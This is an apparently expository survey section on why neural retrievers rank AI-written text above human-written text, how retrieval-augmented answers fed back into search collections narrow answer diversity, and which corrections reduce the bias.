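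All four dense retrievers in the study favored the AI-written versions on both datasets. On SciFact, the dense retriever ANCE put a relevant AI version first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3%. The rerankers favored AI versions more strongly. After the reranker monoT5 reordered BM25's results, an AI version came first for 39.7% of queries and a human-written one for 19.7%. BM25 on its own favored the human versions, by 26.7% to 21.0%.

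Dai and colleagues summarize such differences with a measure called Relative Δ:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{AI}}}{\tfrac12\,(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{AI}})}\times100\%$$

NDCG is the ranking score from the last section. For the human score, every AI passage counts as irrelevant, and for the AI score, every human passage does. If only the first result counts, the two scores are the percentages above, so ANCE gets (15.3 − 24.7)/20.0, or −47.0%. Negative values mean the AI versions ranked higher. The scale runs from −200% to +200%, which makes moderate preferences look large. For example, when ANCE's first result was relevant, it was the AI version about 62% of the time.

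### Is predictable text mistaken for relevant text?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the AI versions had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model found them easier to predict. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because the model mostly picks likely words. Dense retrievers usually start out as language models such as BERT, so they might keep some preference for predictable text.

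Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argued that this preference causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable, and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. But these correlations are between the averages for each temperature. Averaging removes most of the variation between passages, so they don't measure how much perplexity matters for a single passage.

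To estimate the size of the effect, Wang and colleagues had to deal with the fact that passages on different subjects differ in both predictability and relevance. They used an instrumental variable, a standard method in economics. It requires something that changes perplexity but is unrelated to the subject of the passage, and they chose the source of the text, $S$ (1 for AI, 0 for human). The first step predicts each passage's perplexity from its source alone. The second estimates how the retriever's score changes with that predicted perplexity. Because $S$ has only two values, the two steps amount to a simple ratio:

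$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\bar R_{\text{AI}}-\bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{AI}}-\bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average relevance score and $\bar P$ the average perplexity. If the AI versions score 0.3 higher and their perplexity is 0.5 lower, the estimated effect is −0.6 per unit of perplexity. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on three datasets. The estimate was negative in 16 of the 18 combinations, and significantly so in 10.

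This ratio attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, which is correct only if the source affects the score in no other way. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption, but rewriting also changes a passage's length, vocabulary and sentence structure. If a retriever favored short passages and the rewrites were shorter, the formula would still produce an apparent effect of perplexity. The regression therefore shows that AI versions often score higher, but not why. The temperature experiment is better evidence on the cause because the same model wrote all the rewrites, although temperature can also affect more than perplexity.

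Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why retrievers would behave this way. Let $L_1$ be the loss for predicting words, $L_2$ the loss for matching a document to a query, and $\mathbf d$ the document's vectors. Under certain conditions,

$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \mathbf d}=\mathbf K\odot\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial \mathbf d}$$

where $\mathbf K$ contains only positive numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A small change that makes the text easier to predict then also makes it look more relevant. The proof assumes that the vectors of a query and its relevant document point in the same direction, that the weights of the word-predicting layer are close to orthogonal, and that training for retrieval doesn't disturb the link between this layer and the rest of the network. It also replaces one of the network's standard operations with a simpler one.

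Later results fit neither of this argument's two predictions well. If the argument is right, source bias comes from the language model a retriever is built on, so it should appear before the retriever is trained on relevance labels. More accurate retrievers should also be more biased.

### Retrievers that never saw relevance labels

All the dense retrievers in the original experiment had been through the same kind of training, on MS MARCO queries and the passages that people had marked as relevant to them. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested four retrievers with and without this training. Beforehand, the retrievers had learned only from unlabeled text or automatically generated queries. The table gives Relative Δ for the first result. (The formula in their paper lacks the ½, which would halve every value, but the values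 they report match the original formula.)

| Retriever | SciFact, before MS MARCO | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before MS MARCO | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had no common preference, and E5 strongly favored AI text on one dataset and human text on the other. Afterward, seven of the eight values were negative, indicating a preference for AI text. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift toward AI text, but in three of the eight cases the retriever moved toward human text. It seems more accurate to say that the training replaced varied preferences with a fairly common one for AI text.

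Contriever is the best evidence because both of its versions are published models and the trained one is slightly more accurate. Xion and Nejdl's own training seems to have damaged some of the other retrievers. AugTriever Hybrid All put a relevant passage first for 47% of SciFact queries before the training and 9% after it, so the −71.4 is based on fewer than 30 queries.

Even for Contriever, the SciFact figures are less certain than they look, because the test has only 300 queries. Before the training, the human version came first for 83 queries and the AI version for 68. After it, the counts were 72 and 93. Either gap alone could be due to chance. The reversal on NQ320K, which has 7,830 queries, is much more certain.

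Other training data had different effects. After training on human-written NQ320K passages, all four retrievers favored human text, with Contriever at +96.4. After training on Llama 2 versions of the same passages, Contriever favored AI text, at −49.7. Familiarity with particular texts may explain part of this, since the training and test passages came from the same collection. Training on human-written SciFact abstracts gave mixed results, while training on AI versions led to a preference for AI text in seven of eight cases. This is a practical concern because companies often use language models to generate training examples.

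Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation directly. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure how predictable a passage was to the retriever itself. They counted how often the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the ranking, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. The rates were close to or below 50%, including 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO. This counts against the perplexity explanation, but not decisively. The layer came from the original BERT, and training may have changed the retriever enough to make the layer's predictions noisy. A noisy measure would give rates near 50% even if the explanation were right.

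### What relevance labels can teach

Most MS MARCO passages were written before AI text was common, so if training on them teaches retrievers to favor such text, it does so by accident. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a much larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The datasets come from the benchmark in *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which extends the rewriting experiment to many existing test collections, including web pages, financial questions and biomedical papers.

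Huang and colleagues measure source bias with ΔNDSR@5, which looks at who wrote the top five results:

$$\Delta\text{NDSR@5}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The value of $s_i$ is +1 if the passage at rank $i$ is human-written and −1 if it is AI-written. The weights for the five ranks are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. If AI passages hold ranks 1, 3 and 5, they have a combined weight of 1.89 and the human passages have 1.06. The result is (1.06 − 1.89)/2.95, or −0.28, on a scale from −1 (all AI) to +1 (all human). Unlike Relative Δ, this measure counts irrelevant passages, so the two can't be converted into each other.

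The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, significantly so in 61. Their averages were between −0.099 and −0.115, meaning AI passages held about 55% of the weight in the top five instead of 50%. The bias was consistent but not large. Results for the other retrievers were mixed. Of the five general-purpose embedding models, which learn from many kinds of text pairs, GTE favored AI text on 13 datasets and BCE favored human text on 12. The three retrievers trained without relevance labels also differed in which text they favored.

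Huang and colleagues then trained those three on MS MARCO. On the MS MARCO test set, Contriever's score fell from +0.280, a clear preference for human text, to +0.012, which is nearly neutral. SimCSE's fell from +0.384 to −0.053. Of the 42 combinations, 34 moved toward AI text. In the other eight, the retriever had already favored AI text, and the training weakened that preference. The smaller study by Xion and Nejdl found the same pattern.

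The proposed reason is that the passages people marked as relevant differ from other passages in style as well as subject. In MS MARCO, their perplexity is about 0.21 standard deviations lower, and they use slightly rarer, more specific words. AI rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways, with perplexity about 0.27 standard deviations lower. A retriever that learns to favor the style of relevant passages would then also score AI text higher.

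The contrastive loss used in training does nothing to prevent this. For a passage with content $m$ and surface features $a$, the score that minimizes the training loss is

$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_+(m\mid q)}{p_-(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_+(a\mid q,m)}{p_-(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

where $p_+$ describes the relevant passages, $p_-$ the wrong ones, and $C(q)$ is the same for every passage. The first term rewards the right content and the second rewards style. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant ones and 40% of the wrong ones have polished prose. Polish then adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the score. The style term disappears only if both groups have the same mix of styles.

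Huang and colleagues also found signs of this preference inside the retrievers. Replacing a human passage with its AI version shifted the passage's vector in a similar direction across datasets. This direction partly matched the direction from wrong passages to relevant ones. The match was stronger than chance for most datasets, but near or below that threshold for a few.

Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, perplexity correlated only weakly with the scores of individual passages (between −0.033 and −0.021), so it explains at most roughly 0.1% of the variation. This is compatible with the much stronger correlations in the temperature experiment, which compared averages over rewrites of the same passages. Most of the variation among millions of pairs comes from whether a passage is on the right subject. When two passages have nearly the same content, as in these tests,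 a small effect of style can decide which one ranks first. Perplexity is probably one of several contributing cues rather than the main cause.

Results for retrievers trained on Natural Questions conflict. Xion and Nejdl found that this training made retrievers favor human text. But Huang and colleagues tested a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' published dense retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favored AI text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. Its training added a hard negative from all of Wikipedia to each question, which on this account lets a retriever learn style. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may have been trained on right and wrong passages that were more alike, and they were also trained on the collection used to test them. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

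### Length explains part of the bias

Llama 2's rewrites in Cocktail are mostly shorter than the originals, by up to 19%, and dense retrievers are known to favor short passages. Huang and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human text. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favored the AI version in 64 of 70 combinations, but the average bias shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05.

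Length seems to explain much of the bias's size, but it doesn't explain its direction. The longer versions put AI text at a disadvantage, which suggests that the preference at equal length lies between the two averages. This estimate is rough because the rewriting model changed too, and Qwen's style may differ from Llama 2's.

### Word matching depends on who wrote the query

Word-matching methods such as BM25 favor documents whose words resemble those of the query, which is a simpler explanation for BM25's preference for human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other word-matching methods with human queries and with versions that GPT-4 had rephrased. The methods favored human documents for human queries and AI documents for AI queries, so they have no fixed preference for either source.

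This matters more for RAG than for ordinary search because in RAG a language model often rewrites the query. An operator might choose BM25 to avoid source bias and then reintroduce the bias by adding a query rewriter. The effect also depends on which model wrote the documents. In the original experiment, BM25's preference for human abstracts disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the AI versions instead of Llama 2.

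### Are the AI versions simply clearer?

If a rewrite makes a passage easier to understand, ranking it higher is arguably good search rather than bias. To check this, Dai and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of human and AI text from each dataset without saying which was which. The majority judged the two equally relevant in 98% to 100% of pairs and equal in quality in 86% to 90%. The remaining quality judgments were split about evenly between human and AI text.

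This makes a large difference in quality unlikely. However, the raters were the researchers and their colleagues, and only about half of the pairs were rated equal in quality by all three. A small difference could easily go unnoticed among 50 pairs, and it might be enough to explain a preference of 55 to 45.

The accuracy scores in these studies don't refute the objection either. Both versions of a passage have the same relevance label, so a retriever gets the same score if it returns a muddled version instead of a clear one. The finding about training data doesn't refute the objection and may support it. People may have marked fluent passages as relevant because they answered their questions better, in which case the retriever learned a useful preference.

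Even so, fluency is a much worse guide to quality once language models can produce it easily. Polished prose on the older web was at least some sign of effort, but a model can write a false passage as smoothly as a true one. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. They also accept that readers may benefit from the rewrites, while authors lose an incentive to write if copies of their work outrank the original.

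A direct test would give readers, or a generator, either the human-written or the AI-written version and compare how many questions they answer correctly with each. If they answered more correctly with the AI versions, it would be hard to justify correcting the ranking for the reader's sake, though the argument about authors would still apply.

### Rewritten passages are not the web

Nearly all of this evidence comes from collections that pair each human passage with an AI-written version of it. This isolates style well, but real AI-written pages on the web usually have their own content, may contain invented facts, and may be written to rank well. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI page displaces a better human one. HC3 is a more natural collection, with about 24,300 questions answered separately by people and by ChatGPT. The word-matching study used it alongside rewritten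 texts, and researchers could test dense retrievers on it in the same way.

The results also depend somewhat on the model that writes the text. When Huang and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 passages with Qwen3-32B rewrites on five datasets, the five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favored the AI versions on every dataset. But when Wang and colleagues ran tests on SciFact, five of six retrievers showed less bias with GPT-4 rewrites than with Llama 2 rewrites, and one retriever slightly favored human text.

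Most of the retrievers are also old, small models from 2020 to 2024. Many newer retrievers are large language models adapted to produce vectors, and the mathematical argument by Wang and colleagues doesn't cover these. *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2026) reports that language models favor generated content during retrieval, but in the test by Balog and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rewritten passages slightly lower relevance grades than the originals. It is therefore unclear whether current retrievers have the bias. An operator could test for it in one system by rewriting a few hundred of its own documents.

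### Reducing the bias, and what it costs

Wang and colleagues propose correcting the scores for perplexity, a method they call Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC):

$$\tilde R_{q,d}=\hat R_{q,d}-\hat\beta_2P_d$$

Because $\hat\beta_2$ is normally negative, the correction raises the score of less predictable passages. It needs no retraining. The operator estimates $\hat\beta_2$ from 128 training examples and can compute each passage's perplexity in advance. Wang and colleagues estimated it on web passages and applied it to three datasets. These are averages over their six retrievers, with Relative Δ for the bias and NDCG for accuracy, both for the top three results:

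| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages (DL19) | −28.5 | +6.6 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Biomedical papers (TREC-COVID) | −54.1 | −24.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) | −8.4 | +19.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 |

CDC worked well on the kind of text used to calibrate it. On scientific papers, there was little bias before the correction, which created a larger bias in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell by less than two points in 17 of the 18 combinations. In the other, the BERT retriever lost 7.8 points on biomedical papers. CDC also penalizes predictable text regardless of who wrote it, so it will push down a human-written page in plain, conventional prose and may spare AI text generated at a high temperature.

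Another remedy changes the training data, and it doubles as the best test of the explanation by Huang and colleagues. If retrievers learn style because the relevant and wrong passages differ in style, choosing wrong passages with the same style should reduce the bias. They trained the same BERT model on MS MARCO in four ways and averaged the results over 14 datasets:

| Wrong passages used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | Accuracy (NDCG@5) |
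|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other questions in the same batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Relevant passages for other questions, chosen by BM25 as close matches | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Same-batch passages plus a hard negative from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only a hard negative from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In the first two rows, somebody had marked every wrong passage as relevant to a different question, so right and wrong passages had a similar style. The bias was about a quarter of its usual level, and accuracy was 0.015 to 0.018 lower than with the standard method in the third row. The wrong passages in the second row were difficult, yet the bias stayed low, so difficulty alone doesn't cause the bias.

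These averages somewhat overstate the remedy's effect, because preferences for human text on some datasets cancel preferences for AI text on others. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, fell only by about half. The remedy also requires training a new retriever, which many operators can't do.

Huang and colleagues also tried removing the style cue from a finished retriever. They averaged the shift from human to AI versions over 1,100 pairs of passages from other datasets, which gives a direction $n$ of length 1. They then subtracted the part of each passage's vector $v$ that lies along it:

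$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle\,n$$

For example, if $v$ is (3, 4) and $n$ is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). Across the 14 datasets, the method left 13% of the average bias for ANCE but 68% for a retriever called DRAGON. A single direction can't capture every difference in style, and for one Wikipedia-based passage, the AI version had shifted in the opposite direction. In a comparison on five datasets, the method left about 51% of the bias, while CDC left about 65%.

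Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy after removing this direction. They found that it overlaps with the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages, so removing it could make the search worse. An operator should measure accuracy before adopting this step.

The easiest remedy may be to choose a different retriever. On average over the same 14 datasets, BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, had a bias of −0.013 and an accuracy of 0.601. DRAGON, the retriever with the most consistent preference for AI text, had a bias of −0.099 and an accuracy of 0.594. BGE's combination of lower bias and slightly higher accuracy also counts against the prediction that more accurate retrievers must be more biased. But BGE's bias reached −0.150 on a set of financial questions, so a retriever with a low average bias still needs to be tested on the documents that the system will search.

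## What happens when AI-written answers become sources for later answers?

Some of the AI-written pages that AI search tools cite are answers from other AI systems. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited the pages that four of these tools cite. Among the sites that supplied the most AI-written pages was factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool".

This can become a loop. A system answers a question, somebody publishes the answer, and a search engine indexes the page. A system then retrieves it for a later question and writes a new answer, which somebody may publish in turn. In the notation of the first section, if somebody publishes the answer to question $q$ in round $i$, the next collection of documents is

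$$D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{G(\text{prompt},\,q,\,R(q,D_i),\,K)\}$$

When AI-written answers become sources for later answers, the documents change but the model's parametric knowledge $K$ does not. In model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024, $K$ changes because developers train each new model on the previous one's output. After several generations of models, the output becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original training data.

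*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains model collapse with a die. Suppose you roll it ten times and then reweight it so that each number's probability equals its share of the rolls. About 73% of the time, at least one number will be missing from the ten rolls, and a missing number can never come up afterwards. Retrieval could narrow answers in a similar way, and perhaps faster, because an answer depends on about ten pages instead of billions. The narrowing should also be easier to reverse, since deleting the AI-written pages restores the old collection and the model hasn't changed.

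### How much AI-written text do AI search tools cite?

About half of new English-language articles on the web are mainly AI-written, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. These figures are averages from three AI-text detectors on a sample of 55,400 articles. The line between AI-written and human-written articles is blurry because people also use AI to outline or edit articles they otherwise write themselves, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes.

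The AI-written share of cited pages can be quite different, because search tools don't choose pages at random. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. A detector called GPTZero classified 38.9% of them as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in early June. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the cited pages they could read, another detector, Pangram, classified only about 16% as AI-written.

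The gap is even larger for ChatGPT alone. Allaham and Diakopoulos report 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT, but the total behind the ChatGPT figure includes pages they couldn't read. If they could read 73% of ChatGPT's pages, which is the average rate, its share would be about 10%, roughly a quarter of what Druck and Smith found.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Most of the questions in the Druck and Smith study ask for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages answering them. For the study's other questions, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. No single figure therefore describes how much AI text these tools cite, and someone asking for product recommendations probably gets more of it than someone asking about politics.

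Detector errors explain little of the gap. In Graphite's tests, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.07% of AI-written ones. An independent test is more useful, because Druck and Smith work at Graphite and GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes the research on new articles as a partnership. Epoch AI, a research group, found that GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages. It missed 1% of AI passages written from a simple prompt and 11% of those that imitated a particular author. The 11% falls to 9% if a "mixed" verdict counts as a detection, as it does in the Druck and Smith study. With 1.4% false alarms and between 0.07% and 9% misses, the third section's correction for imperfect judges changes the 38.9% to roughly 38% to 42%.

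The detectors may do worse on ordinary web pages, especially ones that people have edited. Allaham and Diakopoulos took 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI content farms, and Pangram classified 31% of them as human-written. Some of them may have been, but the result is a reason to treat the 16% as a minimum.

Graphite also says that AI-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT", citing a separate study. That is hard to reconcile with the 38.9%, and Graphite doesn't explain the difference. It's also unknown how many of the cited pages came from the same model that later cited them, which is the situation in the most alarming simulation.

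### Ten rounds of feeding answers back

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of the loop. The simulation started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four datasets. Five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each wrote a 100-word background text for every question without search results, and the researchers added these texts to the collection. In each later round, the models read the top five search results and wrote new texts, which the researchers also added.

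The new texts helped search at first. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of questions for which BM25's top five results included the right answer rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over ten rounds, however, this measure of retrieval accuracy fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places. The accuracy of the models' answers hardly changed.

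These two findings can both hold because retrieval succeeds if just one of the top five search results contains the right answer. Suppose only the fifth does, and a person wrote it. If the models overlook it and write five wrong texts, these can push it out of the top five. Retrieval now fails on this question, but the models' answer was already wrong, so answer accuracy stays the same. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer when the models answered correctly, and almost never did when they answered wrongly. A reader who checked a wrong answer against the search results would then find texts that seemed to confirm it.

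Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results on all four datasets. The design makes this nearly inevitable, because by the tenth round the collection held 50 AI-written texts for each question, enough to fill all 50 places. On the web, people publish only a small fraction of the answers they receive, and they keep writing pages of their own.

Retrieval still got worse when later rounds used stronger models. In a version of the simulation that progressed from very small models to GPT-3.5 and others of its time, the share of Natural Questions for which BM25 found the right answer in its top 20 results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%. Answer accuracy rose slightly, from 29.5% to 33.7%, probably because the later models were better. These models and the exact figures are now obsolete, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

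### When the AI-written pages are better than the originals

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, tested a more commercial kind of AI text. They took 1,000 MS MARCO questions and retrieved ten web pages for each from Google. They then told GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, to act as a search-optimization specialist and combine a random selection of these pages into a new article. They generated 20 articles this way for each question and added them to the original ten pages one at a time.

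The table shows how the results changed as the share of AI articles in the pool grew. All figures are percentages, and "model" means GPT-5-nano reranked the results.

| AI articles in the pool | AI articles in the top ten, BM25 | AI articles in the top ten, model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
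| 50 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

At the end, AI articles filled about 80% of the top ten. Picking pages at random would have given 67%, so most of that figure reflects how many AI articles the researchers added. The rankers still favored AI articles, most clearly when half the pool was AI-written.

This preference may not have been a mistake. According to a judge model, 66.8% of the AI articles contained the right answer, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. The difference is plausible because each AI article combined material from several pages. A ranker that favored text with the right answer would have favored the AI articles even if it had no preference for AI writing.

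The loss of independent sources is the more convincing worry. If eight of ten results draw on the same few pages, their agreement adds little evidence. But models tend to give the majority answer when documents disagree, so they may count eight copies of one error as eight separate confirmations. Yu and colleagues infer the loss of diversity from the share of AI-written articles rather than measuring it directly.

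The experiment also can't show whether errors build up over time, because GPT-5-nano always worked from the original pages and never from earlier answers or other AI articles. People can also add false pages to a collection on purpose, and reusing AI-written answers as sources could then keep those falsehoods in circulation.

### Ten different answers become the same answer

Druck and Smith studied the variety of answers instead of their accuracy. In each round, they gave a model a set of web pages and had it answer the same question ten times. The first set of pages came from citations in ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into an online article without changing the content, and used these self-written articles as sources in the next round. They did this in three ways:

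- Replace All: self-written articles replace every page after each round, for ten rounds.
- Replace One: one self-written article replaces one original page per round, for 20 rounds.
- Search: each round adds one self-written article to a pool that keeps the original pages, and a retriever picks the ten best chunks, for 30 rounds.

For questions that compare named things, such as products or places, Druck and Smith count the answers as collapsed when all ten name exactly the same ones. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they had GPT-5.2 compare ten pairs of answers, and all ten pairs had to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. In a control without self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict and didn't collapse. The table gives the percentage of questions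 with collapsed answers:

| Design and model | Comparisons, start | Comparisons, end | Other questions, start | Other questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 11.1 | 97.8 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |
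| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

When asked "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", GPT-5.2 initially named xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom many of the first answers had mentioned, was in none. Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, and different streamers survived each time, so survival depended partly on luck. Across the Search simulations, even names that had appeared in all ten of the first answers dropped out about 7–10% of the time.

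In Replace One, the share of comparison questions with collapsed answers rose from 3.0% to 22.8% after a single article was replaced with one the model had written. Replacing every page at once raised the share only to 28.7%.

These results are less worrying than the word "collapse" suggests. In Replace All and Replace One, the researchers put the self-written articles straight into the context, so these designs assume that a search would find them. The Search design includes a retriever, but the articles compete only with the handful of pages that ChatGPT originally cited. On the web, they would compete with every other page on the subject, including new ones, and many would never rank. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they didn't simulate new pages from other authors and haven't shown that the collapse is happening in practice. Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in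 search results and AI answers, has a commercial interest in the subject. It has published the raw data, so others can check the results.

It's also debatable how much is lost when ten answers become one. The first ten answers differed because the model picks its words partly at random, which isn't the same as representing different views. A person who asks once sees one list either way. The loss is clearer across many users, because everyone gets the same list, and items can disappear from it by chance rather than on merit. The simulations don't measure whether the final lists were worse than the first ones.

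### Do generators prefer their own writing?

In the second round of Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat cited about 39% of the self-written articles it received, 9% of the AI-written original pages and 7% of the human-written ones. So AI authorship alone made little difference. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page on eight aspects of quality, such as accuracy and how directly it answers the question, and then fitted a regression:

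$$c=\beta_0+0.26\,s-0.01\,a+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\beta_k x_k$$

Here $c$ is how often the model cites the page, $s$ is 1 for a self-written article, $a$ is 1 for an AI-written original page, and $x_k$ are the quality scores. At equal quality scores, being self-written added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-written added nothing.

Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-preference, but a simpler explanation is that each article already contains a complete answer to the question. The model had just written it to answer that question from the same sources, so it is probably close to what the model would write next. A few scores from 1 to 5 may not capture this advantage, and a careful summary by a person might attract just as many citations. Druck and Smith say they can't tell whether the preference is for content or style, and they plan to test whether one model also over-cites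 another's articles.

Older experiments suggest that a passage's content matters more than whether a model recognizes its own style in it. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan, Sun and colleagues gave models two passages of similar length, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that a model had written from memory. They kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. When that was the Wikipedia passage, GPT-4 was right on only 17.7% of the Natural Questions items, though it had answered them all correctly with the Wikipedia passage alone. When the generated passage was the right one, GPT-4 scored 91.3%. The questions on which only the Wikipedia passage was right made up about 6% of the dataset for GPT-4, so the overall loss of accuracy would be much smaller.

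They summarize the preference as

$$\text{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. The value should be −1 when only the retrieved passage is right. For GPT-3.5, it was 0.66 on Natural Questions. It stayed about the same (0.68) on questions where the model's answer from memory differed from both passages, so agreement with what the model already believed doesn't explain it.

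Tan and colleagues found two better explanations for the preference. The generated passages resembled the questions more closely than the retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. The generated passages were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of about 100 words that could begin or end mid-thought. When the researchers truncated the generated passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's DiffGR on a comparable set of questions fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Operators can therefore reduce the preference by splitting documents at natural breaks.

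*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separated style from content more directly. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B had to answer from either a human-written passage or their own paraphrase of it, neither showed much preference for its own version. But when GPT-3.5 had written a passage to answer the question, it chose that passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, compared with 38% and 57% for Llama 2. The self-written articles in the RAG Collapse simulations were also written to answer the question.

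Both models also chose a true human-written passage over their own false one in 67–81% of cases, which seems to contradict the GPT-4 result. But the two experiments produced their false passages differently. Chen, Jin and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into a paraphrase of a true passage, much like the entity swaps in the second section, which leave clues to the right answer. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model wrote a coherent passage around its own error. AI-written errors on the web are probably more like the second kind.

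Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested whether models prefer their own text to that of other models. He reanalyzed a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, papers and films. If $y_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ picks model $i$'s text over the human one, then

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

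where $a_i$ is how appealing model $i$'s text is to all the models, $b_j$ is how much model $j$ likes AI text in general, and $\gamma$ is the extra preference for its own. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Over all three categories, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

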